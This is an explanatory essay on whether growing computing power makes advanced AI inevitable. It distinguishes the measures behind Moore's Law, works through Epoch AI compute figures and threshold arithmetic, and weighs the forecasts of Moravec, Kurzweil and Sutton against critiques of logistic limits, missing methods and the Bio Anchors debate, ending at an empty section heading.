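# Does exponential growth in computing power make advanced AI inevitable, and does Moore's Law still hold?

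## The question and the measures it depends on

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years, which is what "Moore's Law" now usually means. Since the 1980s some writers have argued from trends like this that exponential growth in computing power makes advanced AI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people) inevitable.

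Recent evidence about Moore's Law seems contradictory. Many people in the chip industry call the law dead. Yet the research institute Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI*, estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, faster than either version of Moore's Law. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has made both kinds of claim. In January 2025, as TechSpot reported, he said that Nvidia's systems were "progressing way faster than Moore's Law". Fourteen months later, Huang (2026) said in *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang* that the law "has run out of steam".

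The remarks conflict only if they concern the same quantity. In the keynote, Huang described Moore's Law as performance doubling every couple of years at about the same price, whereas Moore's forecast was about components and their manufacturing cost. The Chipletter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore complaining that people had come to apply his name to almost any straight line on a logarithmic chart of the semiconductor industry.

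### Four quantities that often share one name

Strictly, Moore's Law is about the number of transistors per chip, the tiny switches that make up most of a chip's components. Moore had counted 50 to 60 components on the most complex circuits of 1965 and projected 65,000 for 1975, a thousandfold rise, or ten doublings in ten years. He meant the number at which each component was cheapest to make, rather than the most that engineers could fit on a chip, which is why he later said that the law was really about economics. As The Chipletter recounts, Moore attributed the popular version, a doubling every 18 months, to his Intel colleague Dave House, who reasoned that performance would double sooner than the transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster.

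Engineers usually measure a chip's performance in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Until about 2006, performance rose closely with transistor counts because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, which let chips run faster without running hotter. Since that rule failed, doubling a chip's transistors has no longer brought a matching gain in speed. Performance figures also depend on the number format. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a comparison that switches formats can show a doubling that comes only from the switch.

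Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips of different kinds in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak rates come from specification sheets, and a chip's performance in practice also depends on its memory, its software and the network that links it to other chips.

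Price-performance is the computing performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It can change quite differently from performance per chip because better chips often cost more. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2016. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance but costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Epoch AI calculates price-performance for a quarter by dividing the total performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them. Nvidia, which charges high margins, therefore has the most weight in the average because it receives most of the spending.

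The last of the four measures is the world's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Its database put their combined computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), from the technology news site The Decoder. The second number is smaller because many of the chips are weaker than an H100. Both estimates include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed in a data centre.

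Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. A company can raise it quickly by giving a model a larger share of its chips or training it for longer, even in a year when the world adds little computing capacity.

### Stock, flow and doubling time

The compute stock is all the AI computing capacity in existence at a given moment. New capacity is the amount added to that stock by AI chips sold in a given quarter or year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. By that estimate, two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year came from chips sold during the year.

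The total stock of computing capacity and the new capacity added each year need not grow at the same rate. If new capacity grows by a constant factor every year, the stock eventually grows by that factor too. If new capacity holds steady, the stock rises by the same amount each year until chips begin to wear out. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. With flat sales, the stock would stop rising after about that long, because each year's purchases would only replace the chips going out of service. Exponential growth in total compute therefore requires exponential growth in the capacity sold each year. While that lasts, wear hardly matters, because older chips make up a small share of the total. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, for example, chips more than four years old account for under 3% of all the capacity ever sold.

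Sources state growth sometimes as an annual factor, sometimes as a percentage and sometimes as a doubling time. A factor of 2.5 is the same as growth of 150% a year. If g is the annual growth factor, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

For g = 2.5, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.916, or 0.76 years, which is about nine months. Moore's doubling every two years corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.41 a year. Compounded over ten years, the lower factor multiplies a quantity by 32 and the higher one by about 9,500.

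### Where new capacity comes from

Two identities connect these measures:

new capacity = chips sold × performance per chip

new capacity = spending × price-performance

Multiplying spending by price-performance gives the same total compute as multiplying chips sold by performance per chip. Spending is chips sold times the price per chip, and price-performance is performance per chip divided by that price, so the price cancels. Neither calculation includes transistors per chip, which matter only through their effect on performance. Total compute can therefore grow while transistor counts stand still, provided that factories make more chips and customers buy them.

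New computing capacity has already grown for a period without any change in the processor's transistors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly sales of the H100 and the H200 (the same processor with more memory) rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, a factor of 14. Each of these chips counts as one H100-equivalent, so the new capacity from them also rose 14-fold. Multiplying spending by performance per dollar gives the same result. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on these chips rose from $1.83 billion to $22.96 billion, a factor of 12.5, while a slightly lower real price raised performance per dollar by about an eighth.

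The mix changed in 2025, when better chips contributed more to the growth in new capacity than extra spending did. The quarterly figures in the same data add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and about $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63%. Performance per dollar rose 91% as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation took over, so new capacity grew about 3.1-fold.

The first identity also applies within a single machine. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, uses Epoch AI's data to break down the growth in performance of leading AI supercomputers since 2019. Performance rose about 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips per machine and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. On those figures, better chips alone would have given 1.6-fold annual growth.

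These identities are bookkeeping and don't predict anything, but they show the assumptions behind a forecast. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while price-performance improves at the 1.49-fold annual rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, spending on AI chips must grow by about 68% a year. If chips stopped improving, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year as well.

### The argument in four premises

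With the measures in place, the inevitability argument can take a form precise enough to test:

1. The world's total compute grows exponentially.
2. The growth will continue for long enough.
3. Advanced AI needs some finite amount of compute.
4. Once that compute exists, someone will find the method and build advanced AI.

Premise 1 is a measurable claim about the present and recent past, and it does not include Moore's Law. The end of transistor scaling matters to the argument only to the extent that it slows improvement in performance per chip or price-performance. A critic who shows that transistor counts have stalled still has to show that more chips and more spending will not make up the difference.

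Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other, because "long enough" means long enough to reach the amount that premise 3 supposes. Nobody knows that amount. The argument can tolerate a good deal of ignorance about it, however, thanks to a property of exponential growth:

years needed = doubling time × log₂ (compute needed / compute available now)

If an estimate of the compute required turns out to be a thousand times too low, the requirement will be met about seven and a half years late at a doubling time of nine months, or twenty years late at Moore's two years. An error that large would ruin most engineering forecasts, but here it only causes a delay, as long as the growth lasts. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2, since if growth flattens early, supply may never make up a thousandfold shortfall. Algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that reach the same result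 with less compute, strengthens the argument by lowering the requirement while the supply rises.

One defense of premise 3 starts from the human brain. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence, Chalmers (2010) reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. If so, some finite amount of compute is sufficient. A critic can reject this by holding that the brain does something no computer can reproduce.

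To connect premises 1 and 3, the argument must also assume that somebody will concentrate enough of the world's compute on one project. Premise 1 is about the world's total, but a developer can train a model only with the compute it can bring together. If enormous capacity were scattered over millions of small jobs, the model in question might never be trained.

Premise 4 combines a claim about discovery with a claim about motive. On discovery, Chalmers disagreed with those who extrapolated from hardware, because he thought the main bottleneck was software. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took nearly the opposite view in January 2026. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and requires little beyond data and raw computation. On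 motive, he holds that if one company declined to build it, others would build it almost as quickly.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who accept all four premises may still disagree about what follows, because "inevitable" can carry claims of very different strength.

Advanced AI is inevitable outright if it will happen no matter what anyone does. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the debate, the political scientists Fisher and Severini call the belief that technology is bound to transform humanity "strong transformationalism". They attribute it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was more certain of the outcome than of how it would come about, and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes the merger of human and machine intelligence as destiny.

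Advanced AI is inevitable on trend if it will arrive as long as present growth continues. A person can accept this claim while doubting that growth will continue. Fisher and Severini report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly thinks a "posthuman" future depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and that he regards both as likely but neither as guaranteed.

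"Inevitable by default" means that advanced AI will happen unless people make a deliberate and sustained effort to prevent it. The closest term in the philosophical literature is "absent defeaters", a condition Chalmers attaches to every step of his argument. His defeaters also include disasters, such as nuclear war, and a lack of desire to go on. Prinz (2013), replying to him, therefore read the conclusion as "likely, but not quite inevitable". If a defeater were anything that stops the outcome, "it will happen absent defeaters" would be true of every event, so Chalmers limited the term to things that keep intelligent beings from using an ability they already have. Claims about trends need a similar limit. If "the trend continues" already includes the arrival of advanced AI, the prediction that advanced AI will arrive if the trend continues is true by definition and uninformative.

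The claim that advanced AI is inevitable outright, whatever anyone does, is hard to reconcile with the second growth identity. New capacity is spending times price-performance, and people decide each year how much to spend, so the claim must explain why buyers could not stop buying. Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", but he argues from incentives. He says the technology is worth too much for companies to give up, and that if democratic countries held back, authoritarian ones would carry on, with no means of enforcement to stop them. This supports inevitability by default rather than outright, and it relies on a judgement that people will not make the effort needed to prevent powerful AI.

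## The case that growing compute makes advanced AI inevitable

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing the brain does, extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing, and concluded that hardware to match the brain would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s".

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibers leave the human retina. Each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the whole image refreshes about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

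1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 to get 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He separately estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, counting one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons.

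Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a similar fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the match is weak support.

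The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected, in a comment published with the paper, that the retina is thin, flat and highly specialized, and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec replied that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much useful computation they achieve. He also conceded that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low.

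### AI at the pace of its machines

Moravec made a second claim, that AI improves as fast as its researchers get faster computers. He argued that the field had disappointed people for so long because its computers were too weak. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Budgets had shrunk as fast as computing got cheaper, and researchers had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same period, programs began to read print and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country.

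The economist Robin Hanson questioned the evidence. Progress had tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought them limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, where faster machines might not help. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computation and accumulated knowledge. When pressed, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he maintained that under the conditions of 1998 computing power determined the rate of progress.

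### The hardware forecast against a chip on sale

Moravec's forecast depended on price as well as speed. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much on imitating one person when millions of people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The best value in his table of historical computers was a 1997 personal computer that provided 119 MIPS per $1,000, about 840,000 times too little. Closing that gap would take just under 20 doublings. That meant waiting until around 2017 if performance per dollar doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing in the late 1990s, or until around 2026 if it doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s.

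The GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card announced in January 2025, is a reasonable test of Moravec's forecast. Nvidia lists its peak speed as 104.8 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, just over Moravec's 100 trillion. It launched at $1,999, roughly what $1,000 in 1997 is worth today. On speed and launch price, the forecast came true in the decade he named.

Buyers now pay much more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* attributes the increase to the AI boom, which has diverted scarce components to data centers. Late in 2026, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* reported that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. Smaller cards are better value. At the $1,119 that Tom's Hardware lists for the RTX 5070 Ti, $2,000 buys about 78 trillion operations per second, which is still close to the forecast.

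This comparison makes Moravec's forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was. A graphics card is only part of a computer, and it reaches its peak rate only when thousands of arithmetic units work at once, whereas his MIPS figures came from tests of ordinary programs. His forecast for memory was much less accurate. He expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it always had, at about one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the memory he estimated for the brain.

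He also misjudged how AI researchers would get their computing power. When a reader suggested investing in a supercomputer for AI, Moravec replied that he preferred to wait, because spending more would bring only a linear increase in computing power, while waiting would bring exponential growth. Instead of waiting, companies spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, and they train their leading models on many thousands of chips at once. A current version of the argument therefore has to include growth in spending as well as the falling price of computation.

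### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Moravec's forecast depended on computing getting cheaper for three more decades, but by 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines were warning that progress in electronics might end within ten years. He pointed out that engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometers wide. Progress then sped up as companies put into production solutions that research laboratories had already developed.

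Ray Kurzweil turned this pattern into a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then leveling off as it nears its physical limits. By then another technology has started to improve, so the speed that $1,000 buys keeps rising.

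On this view, Moore's Law describes only the fifth curve. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and thought computing would keep growing, probably through circuits built in three dimensions. Engineers were also working on optical, DNA and quantum computers, which could serve as alternatives if that failed. One objection is that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on human ingenuity and its own earlier products to grow, and that these have no comparable limit in this century.

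A small model expresses the feedback. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV = abW

Because knowledge (W) grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, and so does computing power (V). If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil found this acceleration in his data, where the doubling time was three years before 1950, then fell to two years, and was about one year by 2001. Exponential growth in this model depends on V rising in proportion to W. If each further advance in knowledge brought a smaller gain in computing power, growth would be slower than exponential.

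Computing performance per dollar has so far grown more slowly than Kurzweil's forecasts imply. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each making 200 calculations per second). He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and ten billion times as much, enough to match all human brains together, around 2049. That would take about 33 doublings, or one roughly every nine and a half months on average. Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 imply a doubling every 1.7 years. New computing capacity does double about every nine months, but much of that growth comes from rising spending. The 2023 forecast also missed. Even with 4-bit numbers, the least precise format in Nvidia's tables, the RTX 5090 peaks at about 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second, a twelfth of Kurzweil's figure.

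The claim that computing power grows exponentially at a steady rate has held up better than the claim that the rate itself is rising. The inevitability argument only needs growth to continue, not to speed up. The succession of technologies matters more to the argument, because it gives a reason to expect growth to continue after transistors stop shrinking. That reason rests on four past transitions from one technology to the next, and calling the pattern a "law" hides a selective choice of examples, according to the *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, which assesses his later book.

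### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Kurzweil argued that advanced AI needs the right software as well as powerful enough hardware, and he expected people to obtain that software by scanning the brain and copying its design. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a reason to think that AI researchers don't need to understand the brain.

Sutton argues that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power can usually improve a program by building in human knowledge of the problem. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation "inevitably becomes available". A general method that can use the extra power then overtakes the hand-built one, whose special features may also make it harder to scale. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows: search, in which a program examines many possible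 courses of action, and learning, in which it improves from data or from its own experience.

He draws the lesson from the history of the field:

- In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search. Most researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
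- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, later went further with more computation and even less built-in knowledge.
- In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes in favor of deep learning.

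These cases are a partial answer to Hanson. Go and language had looked like problems of knowledge, but programs made major advances when learning and search replaced hand-coded knowledge. The cases also support the fourth premise of the inevitability argument, that someone will find the method once the compute exists. If Sutton is right, finding the method is much easier than it looks, because programs can learn most of the knowledge required.

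Sutton's essay does not claim that advanced AI is inevitable. He applies the word "inevitably" to the growth of computation, which he attributes to a generalized Moore's Law that he takes as given. His cases show that compute-intensive methods beat their rivals, but all of those methods could still fall short of advanced AI. People also had to invent them. Computers had been getting faster for decades before anyone built a Go program that could make good use of the speed.

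### The arithmetic of a threshold

Put together, these claims describe a rising supply of compute and a fixed requirement that it must eventually pass. Let A be the compute available now, R the compute required and D the doubling time. After t years the supply is A × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to R and solving for t gives the formula stated earlier:

time to cross = D × log₂(R / A)

Suppose advanced AI needs a million times more compute than is available. The supply would have to double about 20 times, which would take about 40 years at the Moore's Law pace of one doubling every two years. Price-performance has recently doubled every 1.7 years, so a buyer with a fixed budget would need about 34 years. New capacity has recently doubled every nine months, and at that pace it would take about 15 years.

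| Shortfall | Doublings needed | At 2 years | At 1.7 years | At 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 10 | 20 years | 17 years | 7.5 years |
| Millionfold | 20 | 40 years | 34 years | 15 years |
| Billionfold | 30 | 60 years | 51 years | 22 years |
| Trillionfold | 40 | 80 years | 68 years | 30 years |

The argument can work with a poor estimate of R because each further thousandfold increase in R delays the date by the same number of years. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or two and a half years at the fastest pace in the table. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to estimates of the brain that ran from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Assuming that supercomputers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, he expected the best of them to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between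 2015 and 2024, so the thousandfold uncertainty in the requirement shifted his forecast by 11 to 16 years.

Moravec's forecasts show that the predicted date can stay about the same even when the target gets much harder. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s he had raised the requirement to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000, which made the target a hundred times harder per dollar. He still expected computers to reach it by about 2030, because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before.

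A single burst of spending also has a limited effect, because the time it saves grows only with the logarithm of the money spent. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS computers who each needed 100 million MIPS, a million times more. With costs halving every year, they would have the machines in year 20. If their employer dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, those ten would have enough power in year 14, only six years sooner despite a hundredfold concentration of money. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time.

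Errors in the doubling time matter more, because D multiplies the whole result. If computing power is a millionfold short of the requirement, a doubling time of two years instead of nine months adds 25 years. At the nine-month pace, the requirement would have to be ten billion times higher to cause the same delay. A reliable forecast therefore depends more on getting the growth rate right than on estimating the brain's computing power precisely.

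R and A must also refer to the same thing. Blue Gene/L, then the world's largest supercomputer, passed Moravec's threshold of 10^14 operations per second in 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, but a consumer card did so only about 20 years later. Moravec's figure is also only for running a mind that already has its skills. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than those inside them, so training would require about ten more doublings.

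### What the formula takes for granted

The formula relies on the first three of the four premises set out earlier. The first is that compute grows exponentially, which follows from holding D constant. The second is that growth lasts long enough for the supply to reach R, however large t must be. If growth of 2.5-fold a year stopped after ten years, for example, a millionfold shortfall would shrink only to about a hundredfold. Bostrom thought Moore's Law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years. He also noted that physical limits must eventually end exponential growth, since even a civilization spreading into space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time.

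Assigning a value to R assumes the third premise, that a finite amount of compute is enough. R must also be small enough to reach. A program that tried every possibility in a complicated world might need 10^100 times the compute now available. That is 332 doublings, which would take about 250 years at nine months each, and physical limits would stop the growth long before then. Estimates based on the brain are meant to rule out such cases, since the brain uses a modest amount of matter and energy. Later estimates of R differ widely, but those based on the brain are far below what such a program would need.

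The formula leaves out the fourth premise. It gives the date when enough compute will exist, which does not show that anyone will find the right method or want to use it. Bostrom defended those steps separately. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would discover the brain's basic learning principles in about 15 years, and he argued that every step toward human-level AI would bring profit and military advantage, with no natural stopping point. He did not think this made the outcome certain. In 2008, more than two years after he noted that Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's figure, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

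## The cases against inevitability

The threshold formula gives a date for advanced AI only if the doubling time stays constant and enough compute is sufficient to produce it. Critics dispute both conditions. Some expect growth to flatten before compute reaches the required level. Others doubt that anyone can work out that level from the brain, or that people with enough hardware would know how to build advanced AI with it. Still others accept the trend but say it depends on money, supply and political permission, any of which could run out.

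### Growth that flattens too early

Bacteria in a petri dish multiply exponentially until space and food run short, and then their numbers level off. The simplest curve of this S-shaped kind is the logistic. Its growth rate falls as the quantity N approaches a ceiling K:

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

While N is a tiny fraction of K, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with growth rate r.

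In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2011) argues that all real exponential growth is part of a logistic curve. He puts the "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, at no more than about 13% of the ceiling. At 13%, less than eightfold growth remains. If new computing capacity followed such a curve, growth that began at 2.5-fold a year would have slowed only to about 2.2-fold by that point, and uncertain sales estimates could easily hide the change. Capacity would then reach 87% of its ceiling about four years later.

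The weak point is the "knee", where the curve seems to turn upward. A true exponential has the same shape everywhere, so the position of the apparent knee depends on the chart's scale. A steep curve can't show how much more growth is possible, so Modis needed separate evidence of a ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he cited the US economy, whose growth was no longer exponential. He thought the pace of change in general might soon start to fall. Whether or not it has, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year more than a decade later.

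Growth can also fall short without following a logistic curve. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold in the first year, and the logarithm of the growth factor halves every year after that. Compute then grows 1.58-fold in the second year, 1.26-fold in the third and 1.12-fold in the fourth. The total growth approaches

2.5^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.5² = 6.25

Compute rises every year forever and never exceeds 6.25 times its starting level. If advanced AI needed ten times the starting amount, it would never arrive. A gentler slowdown gives a much higher ceiling:

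| Yearly fall in the logarithm of the growth factor | Ceiling on total growth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25-fold |
| 20% | 98-fold |
| 10% | 9,500-fold |
| 5% | 91 million-fold |

To close a millionfold shortfall, the logarithm of compute's annual growth factor must fall by less than about 6.6% a year. If it falls by 5% a year, compute takes about 27 years to reach the requirement, compared with 15 under steady growth, and at 10% it never does. This makes the threshold formula much less reassuring, because when growth is steady, underestimating the requirement only causes a delay, but when growth is slowing, it can mean that compute never reaches the requirement.

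Kurzweil argued that whenever such a curve levels off, a new technology takes over. Aircraft followed that pattern for a while. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it. Ramjets reached their limits at about 3,500 kilometers per hour. Nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster, so the record still stands. By then, aviation had gone through almost as many successions as Kurzweil counted in computing.

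### Where the ceiling lies

Alexander tells the story of the airspeed record in an essay that defends extrapolation. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to people who assume it will end just when they happen to be looking. The United Nations kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, and in country after country they kept falling. Forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to the research organization METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. The team predicted a slowdown, but the next model released beat the prediction.

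When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest mathematical form, a trend that has lasted a years has this chance of lasting at least s more:

a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019. The rule then gives a median forecast of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. If the growth of compute also dates from 2019, it has about a one-in-three chance of lasting the 15 more years needed to close a millionfold shortfall. Starting instead from Kurzweil's century of falling computing prices gives about a three-in-four chance of the trend lasting the 34 more years that a millionfold gain in price-performance would take. The estimate depends mostly on which trend is chosen, and neither probability comes close to inevitability.

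A ceiling on AI capability defeats the inevitability argument only if it is below the level required for advanced AI. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that the ceiling is near human level. The essay lists five limits: compute, algorithms, data, the slow pace of real-world experiments, and the unpredictability of the world. Its evidence on compute is mostly that Moore's Law is slowing, which doesn't account for developers buying more chips. Its case about data is stronger, because developers have already trained AI on much of what people have written, and knowledge that nobody has yet written down takes time to gather.

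One commenter on the essay also expects an S-curve, but expects it to level off far above human level. He points out that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, far slower than computer circuits, and that the brain has to fit through the birth canal. Even the essay's own ceiling allows for a machine as capable as a very intelligent person who remembers all of human knowledge, which would already count as advanced AI. The essay mainly argues against the stronger claim that AI would go on to improve itself explosively.

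### Hardware without a method

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied the record of AI predictions, lists "Moore's Law hence AI!" first in *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*. One of his examples is a 1994 forecast by Eder, who held that the brain had about a million times the raw power of a computer. With capacity doubling every two years, Eder expected computers to match the brain in about 40 years, the same arithmetic as in the threshold table. Armstrong complains that such forecasters hardly ever explain why a computer with the brain's speed or memory should suddenly produce AI. Moravec did mention software in a 1977 forecast, but only assumed that it would keep pace with hardware. Armstrong asks what common scale could be used to compare the two, and where a program such as Excel 2003 would fall on it.

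Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for his warnings about advanced AI, made a fuller objection in 2021 in response to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much training compute advanced AI would need, mostly by analogy with brains and evolution, and compared this with forecasts of how much would be available. Her median date for advanced AI was around 2050. Yudkowsky replied with a fictional dialogue in which he argues with Open Philanthropy and an imaginary Moravec.

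He says that the arrival date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a chart
- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to plot
- how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge, about which almost nothing is known

In the threshold formula, the requirement R is no longer a constant. It falls as knowledge grows, but nobody can predict how fast, so even a good forecast of computing supply can't determine when advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky compares the brain's computation with its power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that advanced AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use electricity very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

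The history of AI gives his point some support. When the supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, its owners did not know how to make it think like a person. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, averaged the results of 107 separate models. According to Yudkowsky, its designers had no standard way to get a better answer by putting that much computing power into one larger model.

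Yudkowsky also questioned Cotra's assumption that steady improvements in algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. On that assumption, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks. Cotra allowed separately for breakthroughs, but he thought nobody could forecast their timing.

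Later results have been mixed for both. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Her model and a 2023 revision of it assumed that effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Closing the gap in requirements, about twelve orders of magnitude, takes 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%.

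Her date therefore failed because of the factor that Yudkowsky had called hard to plot. However, researchers did manage to measure it, and Alexander argues that no new paradigm had overturned her approach by early 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, citing test-time compute, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last, and Yudkowsky had that kind of change in mind. A commenter replies that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it gives a large one-time gain without changing the long-run trend.

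One of Yudkowsky's predictions now looks too pessimistic about compute. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would perform about as well as GPT-4, which did not yet exist, and not much better. Later models perform well above that level, but they relied partly on new training methods and test-time compute, so their performance doesn't show how well a larger GPT alone would have done.

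### Compute as a tool for finding methods

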